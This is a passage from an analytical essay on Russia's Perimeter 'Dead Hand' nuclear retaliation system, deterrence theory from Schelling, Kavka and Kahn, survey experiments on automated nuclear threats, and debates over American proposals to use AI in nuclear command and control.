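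Some of the remaining conflict may arise because people use the name "Dead Hand" for different things. Hines used it for the automatic trigger alone, while Blair and many journalists use it for the whole of Perimeter, so one official could truthfully say that the Dead Hand never existed and another that it was on duty.

Kataev's account still does not fit with a central crew making the decision, because he described a separate automatic trigger at each command missile, which would leave the crew nothing to do. He also told Hines that the missiles were definitely operational by the early 1980s. He may have been remembering a design that his department saw before the military changed or rejected it, but that is a guess, and both he and Korobushin insisted to Hines that the mechanism was still deployed in the 1990s.

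Three men who held different jobs said that a fully automatic design was refused, so that claim is fairly well supported. The evidence for the crew's role is weaker, because almost all of it traces back to Yarynich. It is more likely than not that someone in the bunker had to act before the missiles would launch.

It is unclear how freely that person could have refused. Thompson pointed out to Yarynich that the officer would be a soldier with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that the enemy had just destroyed his country. Yarynich said, "I cannot say if I would push the button." The duty officers who doubted the false alert of the mid-1970s could telephone their superiors, but Perimeter would have given a crew in the sphere authority only after those lines had gone dead.

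### Claims about its present condition

Evidence about Perimeter since the Cold War consists mostly of short public remarks, very few of them by Russian officials. In 1993 Blair wrote that the Russians were spending lavishly to modernise the system and kept it on combat alert at all times. By 2009, according to Thompson, neither Blair nor anyone else in the United States had up-to-date information. Podvig believed that Perimeter still existed but called it "just another cog in the machine".

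Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote in the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that Russia took Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995, at American insistence, as part of the START I arms treaty. The blog Russian Defense Policy, which summarised his article alongside its post *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*, put a question mark after the treaty claim. Russia was retiring the SS-17s that had served as early command missiles, and Timoshenko may have mistaken their removal for the end of the whole system.

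The strongest official evidence against a permanent shutdown came in December 2011, when Lieutenant General Sergei Karakayev, the serving commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told Komsomolskaya Pravda that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He said that if Russia had to retaliate and could not get a signal through to some of its launchers, the command could come from Perimeter's missiles. Karakayev had direct authority over the system, so his statement is strong evidence that it existed. But he described only the relay of an order, and did not say whether sensors could start the process or who would make the decision.

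The next widely reported statement came in November 2018, when Viktor Yesin, a retired colonel general who had headed the main staff of the rocket forces from 1994 to 1996, told the weekly Zvezda that Perimeter was functioning and had even been improved. Yesin had left that post 22 years earlier, though news reports sometimes treat his statement as official confirmation. He was also arguing that Russia should adopt a pre-emptive strategy if the United States put new missiles in Europe. As Russian Defense Policy noted, he did not explain how anyone would activate the system, and he did not mention sensors or a check on communications.

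Yesin doubted that Perimeter could achieve much. By the time it came into use, he said, Russia would have few weapons left and could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. Soviet analysts had reached a similar conclusion. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who had chaired the rocket forces' science committee, told Hines he had calculated that the Soviet Union could launch only two percent of its missiles after a full-scale attack. The rocket forces' institute put the figure at ten percent.

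In November 2020 President Vladimir Putin told military and defence industry officials that Russia had almost finished an "absolutely secure" facility for controlling its strategic nuclear forces. He said that control systems had to keep working even after a nuclear strike. The Moscow Times' *Putin Announces Nuclear Attack-Proof Command Post* (2020) ended with a paragraph about Perimeter, but the remarks it quoted from Putin do not mention Perimeter or automatic launch. If the facility works as he described, it would help living commanders survive and give orders, which would make a dead hand less necessary. It could also house a Perimeter crew, but nothing Putin said indicates that it does.

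### Medvedev's threat in 2025

The Dead Hand returned to the news in the summer of 2025 through an argument on social media. President Donald Trump had called the Russian and Indian economies dead and warned Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president and deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, to watch his words. Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July, telling Trump to recall his favourite films about the walking dead and how dangerous the "dead hand" could be.

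Trump responded the next day by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear missiles or were only nuclear-powered, and he did not mention Perimeter. On 4 August the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played down the order, saying that American submarines were on combat duty anyway and that everyone should be careful with nuclear rhetoric.

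Many news reports explained Medvedev's phrase by describing Perimeter as a working automatic system, but he had not said that it was. As a senior official and former commander-in-chief, he must have known what Perimeter could do, but his message was a taunt and contained no information about it. In the same sentence, he described the dead hand as something that does not exist in nature, which could be a denial, a hint that the system does exist, or a continuation of his joke about zombies.

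## Why a state might want retaliation it cannot stop

Whatever Medvedev meant, he was drawing on the old idea that retaliation is more frightening if nobody can call it off. Suppose a surprise attack has destroyed most of a country's cities, but a few missiles survive, along with someone who can fire them. Deterrence has already failed. Firing the missiles would not bring anyone back, would kill millions of people who had no say in the attack, and might provoke the enemy into destroying whatever was left. The survivor could reasonably decide not to fire, and an attacker who expects that decision has less reason to fear retaliation.

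A country might fail to retaliate because the survivors are unwilling to fire, or because they are unable to once their leaders are dead and communication links are down. Perimeter's designers worked on the second problem, while the theorists who made automatic retaliation famous worried mostly about the first.

### Giving up the choice

The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how to make a threat believable when you would rather not carry it out, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. One of his examples is an army with a bridge behind it. The enemy may keep advancing in the hope that the army will retreat across the bridge. If the army burns the bridge, it can only fight, and the enemy has to decide whether to attack troops who cannot leave. In a phrase Schelling borrowed from accident law, the enemy now has the "last clear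 chance" to avoid a collision.

A dead hand would do the same for a whole country. Once it was switched on, only the attacker could prevent a nuclear exchange, by not attacking. Schelling wrote that a government would not be crazy to make a terrible threat unavoidable, provided the Soviets understood exactly what would follow and had control over themselves. But he doubted that anyone would believe it, because the Soviets would expect an American government to think again and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance".

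Leaders had already tried to gain the benefit of automatic retaliation by threatening it. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically." His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy announced that a nuclear missile fired from Cuba at any country in the Western hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Neither man had a machine that would retaliate automatically. Schelling thought Kennedy's statement was not entirely incredible, and that making it must have raised the chance that one explosion would start an all-out war.

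Most of the threats that Schelling considered hard to make credible concerned foreign territory, such as threats to fight for France or Berlin. He thought a threat to defend the homeland was believable without any special effort, since nobody doubted that federal troops would defend California. A dead hand retaliates for an attack on the homeland, which is the threat that needs the least help to be believed. His argument therefore gives a state less reason to build a dead hand than people who cite him tend to suppose, at least if the worry is that its leaders would be unwilling to retaliate.

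### Kavka's paradoxes

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked what happens if the leaders are morally good as well as rational. He described a "special deterrent situation", in which a defender correctly believes four things:

- Preventing a terrible and unjust attack probably requires a real intention to harm innocent people in return.
- That intention would very likely prevent the attack.
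- The harm threatened is no greater than the harm prevented, or only roughly as great.
- If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka drew three paradoxes from this. It can be right to intend an act that it would be wrong to carry out, because the intention itself prevents the disaster. Yet a rational and good person cannot form that intention, since nobody can rationally intend to do something while seeing conclusive reasons against it. Such a person might therefore have a duty to become worse, perhaps through re-education that made them vengeful enough to mean the threat.

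Kavka noted that a defender could hand control to a "retaliation-agent", either a person known to be eager to punish the attacker or a machine programmed to retaliate. The leader could then stay decent and rational while the threat remained real.

Automation does not remove the moral problem, however. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, the philosopher David Lewis (1984) replied to the first paradox by judging the two acts separately. He argued that forming the intention today can be right, while retaliating tomorrow can still be wrong. With a fully automatic dead hand, nobody acts tomorrow, so switching it on is the only act left to judge. Kavka's case for forming the intention also depended on the risk of actually killing the innocent being small. A machine prone to false triggers would not meet that condition, however good its builders' motives were.

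Both philosophers doubted that real nuclear deterrence often works like this. Kavka thought that bluffing would usually be promising, although a bluff might leak. Lewis called the application to actual nuclear policy "completely bogus". He also listed ways to deter without sincerely intending to retaliate, such as pretending, making retaliation automatic, letting the enemy fear uncontrolled rage, or leaving everyone uncertain. Britain's letters of last resort create that uncertainty with very little effort, because a prime minister may have written "do not retaliate" but no enemy can safely assume so.

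### Kahn's machine and why he rejected it

Kahn took the reasoning to its limit in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. In a passage Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined spending $10 billion on a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its owner would bury it, perhaps thousands of feet down, and connect it to a computer and hundreds of sensors across the United States. The computer would set off the device if, for example, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country.

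Kahn wrote that a doomsday machine seemed the ideal way to deter a direct attack, leaving aside coding errors, which he called an important consideration. He then imagined extending it to smaller offences, with the United States publishing a criminal code for the Soviet Union and the computer blowing up the world if it detected a violation. But the Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The first rule in each code would probably forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine.

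Kahn rejected the device mainly because nobody could control it well enough. Even if it made deterrence as reliable as possible, deterrence could still fail, and a failure would kill too many people too automatically. Giving people control instead of the computer would not have satisfied him, because a few individuals would then hold the power of life and death over everyone. He also thought that building the machine would be about the most provocative act short of an attack. He believed most decision-makers would rather accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, or accept a large risk of surprise attack, than buy one.

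Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, the research organisation he co-founded. It is hard to make a deterrent both inexorable and controllable, and a designer who disregards control ends up with a doomsday machine.

A dead hand is much less extreme than Kahn's Doomsday Machine, since it would only fire a country's surviving ordinary missiles at an enemy. It is closer to his Homicide Pact Machine, an arrangement in which a failure of deterrence automatically leads each country to destroy the other. He thought this had many of the same drawbacks in milder form. Its main advantage was that nobody would be killed by their own country's equipment, a distinction he expected policy-makers to care about more than intellectuals did.

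### The argument in five premises

The case for a dead hand can be set out like this:

1. An attacker holds back if retaliation seems likely enough to outweigh the gains from attacking.
2. After a decapitation strike, people might not retaliate, because they were unable or unwilling to.
3. An attacker might notice this and be tempted.
4. A dead hand would make retaliation much more likely, and the attacker would know it.
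5. The attacks it prevented would matter more than any wars it started or made worse.

It is fairly safe to assume that anyone who decides to attack weighs the chance of retaliation, but no threat can deter an attack caused by a malfunction. This is why Schelling's condition that the Soviets have control over themselves matters.

The second premise is better supported on inability than on unwillingness, since American experts doubt that their own links would survive. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin cite the same problem in proposing an American AI dead hand. Unwillingness is harder to predict. Kavka granted that retaliation might not be wholly pointless, since it could punish the guilty leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world. Lewis thought that a desire for revenge was inseparable from love of one's country, at least for people anything like us. Even Yarynich could not say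 whether he would have pressed the button. An attacker who counted on mercy would be taking a risk, since the person deciding would probably have just lost their family.

Whether that gamble is tempting depends on how much retaliation it takes to deter, and a simple calculation helps here.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose an attacker gains 1 if no retaliation comes and loses 20 if it does. If *p* is the chance of retaliation, the expected value of attacking is:

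(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 20 = 1 − 21*p*

In peacetime, the attacker can do nothing, which is worth 0. Attacking is worth less than that whenever *p* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%, so a 5% chance of retaliation is enough to deter a peacetime attack. If a country's surviving officers already have a 60% chance of retaliating, a dead hand would not change the attacker's decision.

A crisis is different because waiting is also dangerous. Suppose the attacker believes there is a 70% chance that the other side is about to strike, and that being hit first would mean losing 25. That is more than the 20 it would lose to retaliation, because the other side would be attacking with all its weapons instead of only those that survived a first strike. Waiting now has an expected value of −17.5.

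| Situation | Chance of retaliation | Value of striking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the blue | 5% | −0.05 | 0 | Wait |
| Crisis | 60% | −11.6 | −17.5 | Strike |
| Crisis | 95% | −18.95 | −17.5 | Wait |

In this crisis, the chance of retaliation must be above about 88% to deter an attack, far higher than in peacetime. If a dead hand raises that chance from 60% to 95%, it prevents a war. Schelling described this kind of confrontation as the worst, because each side expects to win by moving first and lose by being slow. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), a blog extract from *Arms and Influence*, includes his comparison with 1914, when armies mobilised by railway and found it dangerous to stop.

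With these payoffs, however, the dead hand changes the attacker's choice only if the attacker puts its chance of being struck between about 46% and 76%. Below 46%, the attacker would wait even without the dead hand. Above 76%, it would strike despite the dead hand, and above 80% it would strike even if retaliation were certain.

Switching on the system could also push the attacker out of that range and provoke the attack the system was meant to prevent. If the attacker saw the activation as preparation for war and raised its estimate of the chance of being struck from 70% to 80%, waiting would be worth −20 and striking −18.95, so striking would become the better choice.

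The size of the retaliation matters as well as its likelihood. Yesin doubted Perimeter because Russia would have few missiles left to launch. If a first strike reduced the expected damage from retaliation to 15, an attacker facing the original 70% risk would do better to strike even if it were certain of retaliation.

Real leaders don't have reliable numbers like these, and the exact thresholds mean little. In general, though, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation is probably enough to deter an attack when people are calm, so automation would matter mainly in crises. Crises are also when forces are on alert, people expect an attack, and mistakes are most likely.

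### Nobody fears a secret

A dead hand can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. Daniel Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's, recalls how Stanley Kubrick used this point in the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, in an extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW. In the film, the Soviet leader has installed a doomsday machine but not yet announced it when a rogue American commander sends bombers to attack.

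If the Soviet Union built Perimeter for deterrence, it made a mistake by never announcing the system. Washington may have suspected that such a system existed, and suspicion can deter a little. But a secret system cannot have added much to the existing fear of Soviet missiles.

The objection is weaker today because Karakayev confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed. But an enemy would also need to know whether the system was on, and Russia has never explained how anyone could tell.

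Full disclosure would help an enemy get around the machine. An enemy who knew that Kahn's machine needed five explosions could set off four without triggering it. One who knew where the sensors were could try to destroy or fool them. A state can announce the machine and hide the details, but the enemy then has to accept much of the threat without proof.

### Submarines already do much of the work

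Another objection is that a country with missile submarines doesn't need a dead hand. An attacker can't destroy submarines it can't find, which is partly why Danilevich thought automatic retaliation had lost its importance. In the worked example, one surviving submarine with even a modest chance of firing would deter an attack out of the blue.

Defenders of automation can reply that the crew may never receive an order. Britain addresses this weakness by keeping a letter of instructions in a safe, and the United States addressed it for years through pre-delegation. Both arrangements have risks, but neither lets a faulty sensor start a war.

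The objection is weaker for a country whose submarines are few, noisy or often in port. In *Nukes and AI*, from the podcast ChinaTalk, the guests argue that the United States does not need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does. They also discuss whether future AI could make submarines easy to find. If it did, the United States would lose its best reason for doing without a dead hand. Even then, a dead hand might not be the best replacement, because more mobile missiles or sturdier command posts would also help and would leave the decision to people.

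### No room for restraint

Suppose an enemy fires one missile at a remote base, by accident or as a warning, and kills thousands of people. A president could wait, respond with a single weapon, or accept an apology. If a machine is set to launch the whole arsenal instead, the enemy fires its remaining missiles in reply, and the war kills hundreds of millions.

Schelling saw this difficulty in Kennedy's speech on Cuba, which threatened a full response to any single missile. That threat was inconsistent with the strategy of controlled and flexible response that Defence Secretary McNamara had publicly explained less than six months earlier. It was also inconsistent with Kennedy's own argument, since 1961, for keeping the response in proportion to the provocation. Schelling wrote that the Pentagon liked to have plenty of options, but that deterrence could also require a government to get rid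 of options it would find too attractive in an emergency. Restraint can seem wise after an accident, but someone planning an attack could try to exploit it.

Perimeter's check on communications avoided part of this problem, because generals who could still give orders could choose a limited response or none. An enemy planning a limited attack therefore had a good reason not to strike Moscow, which is arguably an advantage of the dead hand.

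The case for fully automatic retaliation is weaker if a strike kills the leaders but is otherwise small. Their successors might badly want a ceasefire, which an automatic launch would make impossible. They might not get one anyway. In a passage that appears in Isegoria's *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026), Schelling wrote that diplomacy in the middle of a nuclear war would be frantic and noisy work for people who had never been through such a crisis. But even a poor chance of stopping the war is worth a great deal when most of the population is still alive.

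### The designers' other purpose

These objections all concern the dead hand as a way to deter the enemy. Some Soviet insiders described another purpose, restraining their own leaders, and secrecy did not matter for that.

A leader who gets an uncertain warning must either launch at once or risk never launching. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the warning is real. A leader who launches immediately has a four-in-five chance of starting a nuclear war over a false alarm, while one who waits has a one-in-five chance of dying before giving the order. With Perimeter on, the leader can wait and still expect retaliation if the warning is real. This reduces the pressure to launch on warning, even if the Americans have never heard of the system.

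This seems a better reason for building Perimeter than deterrence. It also requires much less automation, because the leader only has to believe that someone will probably retaliate. A bunker crew free to refuse would do nearly as well as a machine. However, the insiders gave this account long afterward, and people who had worked on such a system would naturally prefer to describe it as a safeguard. Perimeter also replaced the danger that a leader would act on a false warning with the danger of a false trigger while the system was on.

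Secrecy reduced the benefit. If the Americans had known that Soviet leaders could wait, they would have had less reason to fear a hasty Soviet launch. In the worked example, if the attacker's estimate of the chance of being struck falls from 70% to 45%, a 60% chance of retaliation is enough to make waiting the better choice.

### Automation as a weapon of coercion

A state could also use automatic launch to get its way in a dispute that it had started. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested this idea with survey experiments. *Delegating Destruction* (2026), their paper, compares a nuclear confrontation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer makes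 a similar commitment, because the computer would carry out even a suicidal threat unless someone had programmed it not to.

Their scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still under Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. Some participants read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed that Putin gave the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

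This imaginary system would use nuclear weapons first, in response to a conventional attack, while Russia's leaders were alive and unharmed, so it is not a dead hand. It is closer to the threats that Schelling considered hard to believe, the kind a commitment device should do most to make credible.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times:

| Study | Participants | Did automation make the threat more believable? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
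|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 British citizens | Yes, by 12.3 points | Yes |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 British citizens | Yes | No significant effect |
| October 2024 | 117 British MPs | No significant effect | Yes, by about 9 points |

The researchers measured belief in the threat by asking for the percentage chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They measured willingness to back down by asking whether Britain should join in using missiles or aircraft anyway. In the first study, 20% of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed joining in, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the human-controlled one. For the later studies, the researchers removed the sentences stating outright that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, which made the test harder because the two versions were more alike.

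In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for the website War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz report an effect on public belief of over 13 points. They describe a sample of over 1,000 citizens, so this figure probably comes from the second study, while the 12.3 points come from the first. The difference is too small to matter much.

The results for MPs are harder to interpret. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop* (2025), the MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 38.5% on average if Putin was in control and 39.1% if a computer was. Yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. In a group of 117, that is only ten or eleven people. The published p-value of about .02 means a gap this large would be fairly unusual if automation had no effect, but a rough calculation from that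 value gives a plausible range of about 1 to 17 percentage points. On the full seven-point scale, the MPs' answers shifted by only 0.18.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and decided not to take the risk. Or the MPs may have thought that voters would more easily forgive them for yielding to something unprecedented. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test either. Chance may also account for part of the mismatch.

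An explicit nuclear threat raised MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating the threat did. When Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons, they put the chance at 34.3%. An explicit threat raised this by about four percentage points, and automating it added about another half a point. A leader who wanted to frighten these MPs could have got almost all of the effect by making an explicit threat and keeping control of the weapons.

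In the first study, automation added over 13 points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake, but it made no significant difference among MPs. Fear of an accident might help the country making the threat by giving the target another reason to back down. It could also discourage that country's leaders from building the system. The MPs' answers are therefore a little worrying, because politicians would make that decision.

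The three studies are decent evidence that an automated threat can frighten people more than a human one, but weak evidence about what a government would do. Between 42% and 47% of the public in the first study still supported crossing Putin's line. A real cabinet would have intelligence briefings, allies and generals to consult, and much more at stake than people answering a survey.

### Bluffing

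The scenario told participants that the machine existed, but a real government would have to decide whether to believe Putin. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that this would be difficult. Leaders rarely like to give up control over important decisions, and no state would show an enemy its launch software, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation brings an advantage, a state would also be tempted to claim falsely that it had automated its launches, to gain that advantage without risking an accident.

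They think such a claim could still work. Recent progress in AI has made it technically believable. A leader losing a war might seem desperate enough to do it, and an autocrat who distrusted his own generals might seem to prefer a computer. Public announcements would put the leader's reputation at stake, and spies might find supporting evidence. In their view, the target may consider backing down even if it thinks the claim has only a reasonable chance of being true.

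How sure an enemy must be that the machine works depends on the situation. In the worked example, an enemy in peacetime needs no convincing, because ordinary forces already deter it. In the crisis, the enemy is deterred only if it puts the chance of retaliation at about 88% or higher. If that chance is 60% without the machine and 95% with it, the enemy must be about 80% sure that the machine is real and switched on. An enemy that was only 50% sure would put the chance of retaliation at 77.5% and strike. A bluff would therefore be least reliable in the kind of crisis where a dead hand could make a difference.

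Bluffing about automation could also do lasting harm. A leader caught lying would find it harder to get later claims believed, even true ones. A successful bluff might persuade the other side to automate for real. Kahn expected the Soviets to respond to an American doomsday machine by rushing to build their own, and they would have had the same reason to do so if the American machine was a fake they believed was real.

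## American proposals for an AI dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) suggested that the United States might have to build an automated nuclear retaliation system using AI. Both men taught nuclear strategy and command systems to Air Force officers. They worried less about whether an enemy would believe an American threat to retaliate than about whether a president would have time to carry it out.

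### The shrinking-time argument

Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Missiles cut that to half an hour or less, but American officials still thought they could respond in time. Lowther and McGiffin argued that newer weapons would end that confidence.

Hypersonic cruise missiles fly under power at about five times the speed of sound. The article quotes an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who thought there might be six minutes between launch and impact. Hypersonic glide vehicles are launched on a ballistic missile, then glide at close to twenty times the speed of sound. They can turn in flight, so the defender may not know the target until the last seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar. An enemy might use them to knock out parts of the command network before the main attack. The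 two men also listed "weaponized artificial intelligence" among the threats, but did not explain how it would reduce the time a president has to respond.

They considered three remedies besides AI. The first was to make American forces harder to destroy, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains, and to decide how to respond after an attack. They objected that this meant accepting many American deaths, the possible loss of the leadership, and damage to the weapons and NC3. The second was to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, a policy they called antithetical to American values but perhaps better than destruction. The third was to station missiles close to America's enemies and hope that shared fear would produce an arms control treaty, but this plan wouldn't work if China refused to take part.

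They did not rule out any of these, and wrote that which path the country took was not their primary concern. Still, they chose the article's title, and they raised the AI system near the start, long before the alternatives.

### What the machine would do

At present the system detects an attack, the president decides how to respond, and the network directs the forces. Lowther and McGiffin wanted to consider having the president decide in advance which response to use for each kind of attack. AI would then detect the attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

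The proposed American system would be better described as automated launch on warning than as the "dead hand" of the title. Perimeter needed nuclear explosions and a loss of communications before it would act, whereas the American system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons. It could launch before any warhead had landed, while the president was still alive and reachable.

As an example of the technology, they cited a Pentagon research programme on software that reasons about how events are connected. They thought a narrow system would be easier to design than one that learns, because a Go-playing program can learn from repeated games but nobody can practise nuclear war that way. They conceded that AI had failed many times and that it might ease the time problem only "to a small degree". In one passage they wrote that AI was perhaps best suited to assisting humans, which is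 hard to reconcile with a machine that decides and directs.

The article leaves out most of what an engineer or a president would need to know:

- what evidence would count as an attack, and how certain the machine would have to be
- whether the president could stop a launch, and for how long
- whether the machine would run all the time or only in a crisis
- what it would do about a single missile, or one of unknown origin
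- what it would do if it lost its sensors
- whether launch crews would still have to act

These gaps leave unclear whether the machine would be a decision aid or would launch a retaliatory strike by itself. The wording suggests the second, but Lowther and McGiffin never said so outright.

Two months later, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He explained that the proposal's title was meant to attract readers to a neglected subject, and that AI was only one of four options. His complaint was fair for some of the coverage. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, summarized the proposal as giving AI control over the launch button, though it later listed the other options.

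But Lowther did not withdraw the controversial part. He repeated that time pressure could require deciding how to respond before an attack was detected, and said AI would play a role if it did. He also argued that sceptics expected perfection from AI when people make mistakes too, and that the country had avoided nuclear accidents through layers of checks, which an AI system would also need. That is reasonable, but checks take time, and he thought the president was running out of it. A president who can refuse to launch is also one of those checks.

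### Whether the minutes are really disappearing

The most detailed rebuttal, O'Brien's *Whither Skynet?* (2019), focused on Russia's new weapons. O'Brien noted that the Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary intercontinental missile, which would give leaders more time. They might not know where each vehicle would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. He was more worried about cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington, but that danger has existed for decades. He believed Russia built the new weapons to get past American missile defences.

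Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, disagrees about glide vehicles. He accepts that they are not much faster than older missiles but thinks they get much closer before anyone detects them, cutting the time for a decision to under ten minutes.

Both may be partly right. A glide vehicle launches on a ballistic missile, so satellites should detect the heat of the launch about as early as usual. But it flies lower than an ordinary warhead, so ground radars would pick it up later. The president would get the first warning on time but wait longer for confirmation. More tracking sensors would help with that, but automation would not, because a machine that launched early would be acting before radar had confirmed the satellite warning.

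Stealthy cruise missiles are a worse problem for both defenders and this proposal. However fast the machine is, it cannot respond to an attack that its sensors miss.

The earlier illustrative timeline for launch on warning allowed ten minutes for detection and assessment and another ten for execution. If AI could complete detection and assessment in two minutes, it would save eight minutes.

| Flight time | Minutes left to decide without AI | Minutes left to decide with AI |
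|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | 18 |
| 15 minutes | −5 | 3 |
| 6 minutes | −14 | −6 |

A negative number means the warheads would land before the silo missiles launched. In every row, AI gives the president eight extra minutes without taking over the decision. Letting AI make the decision too could make a difference in the 15-minute case, where three minutes might be too short for a person to decide. In the six-minute case, it would make no difference unless the AI could also bypass the launch crews, as Perimeter's command missiles did.

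### What submarines do to the argument

If a president ran out of time, the United States would still have its submarines at sea. Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike can probably tolerate some variation in speed, because it can always retaliate. This was his main reason for expecting that the United States would not build the system. He also mentioned automation bias and the lack of real attacks to train an algorithm on.

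Lowther and McGiffin answered that a second strike means someone has already suffered a first one. That is true, but launching on warning would not stop the incoming warheads. Unless the threat of a fast launch deterred the attack, the same Americans would die. A fast launch could destroy some weapons the enemy was holding back, which has some value, but the enemy could fire those weapons as soon as it saw the American missiles coming.

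If the leaders were dead, submarine crews might still never receive an order, but a dead hand built for that situation could wait hours or days to find out what had happened. O'Brien suggested several cheaper alternatives, none of which lets a sensor start a launch. They include mobile command posts, a British-style letter of last resort for submarines, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the next presidential aircraft.

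Lowther and McGiffin combined two problems that need different solutions. Saving silo missiles requires speed, while surviving the loss of the leaders requires launch authority that remains in force after their deaths. Their argument that time to respond is shrinking supports automation only for the silo missiles, the weapons whose loss would matter least to the United States.

The case for an AI dead hand would be stronger if submarines became easy to find. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines and mobile launchers reliably could make a state doubt its ability to launch a second strike and tempt its enemies to attack first. Missiles in silos would then matter more, as would having time to launch them before they were destroyed.

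### Shanahan's two objections

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center when the 2019 article came out. At a conference that September, he said nobody in the department was keener than he was on using AI, but that he paused at one area, nuclear command and control. Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019) reports that he had read the article and that his immediate answer was "No. We do not." His centre had no part in modernising NC3, so this was a senior official's opinion and did not settle policy, but it carries some weight because his job was to find military uses for AI.

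By 2025 Shanahan thought keeping AI away from the launch decision was the relatively easy part. He was more worried about AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional military systems, whose output could reach a president without anyone realising that AI had shaped it. For example, image software could mistake trucks for missile launchers, an analyst could use a chatbot to summarise the reports, and the president could then hear that the enemy is preparing to fire. A person would still make the decision, but it would be based on a mistake that neither the president nor the advisers would know to check for.

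This is a problem for O'Brien's position that AI should only be a decision aid. O'Brien gave a good example of what such an aid could do. In 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba, but analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. Software that connected them sooner would have been valuable, but a false connection made just as quickly could have been disastrous, since American commanders were then planning to bomb and invade the island.

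Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever someone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would help in a crisis lasting days, but much less when leaders have only ten minutes to decide. He admits that there may then be no time to ask how AI shaped the evidence.

### American practice in 2025 and 2026

American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technologies to detect and track possible launches, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). Much of the work around them is manual. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025) describes military operations centres where staff officers type in information or read it out over secure phones, and notes that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems used floppy disks until 2019.

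That article reports a debate in January 2025 on whether AI should process warning data. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that faster analysis would give the president more time to think. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon group that wrote the department's policy on autonomous weapons, replied that there was no training data for nuclear war. Neither wanted AI to decide on a launch. Scharre also said that AI cannot adapt to new situations. That claim was too broad and quickly became outdated as models improved, but his point about data still holds because nobody can check a warning system against real nuclear attacks.

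Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, agrees with Mineiro. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes a March 2025 statement to the Senate by General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command. He said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he saw opportunities to move towards adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. He also promised a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan cited the same testimony six months later, yet wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. That claim is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, unless Shanahan meant only systems that make the decision or carry it out.

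Cotton's successor, Admiral Rich Correll, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026). He was speaking about war in general and was not endorsing automatic launch.

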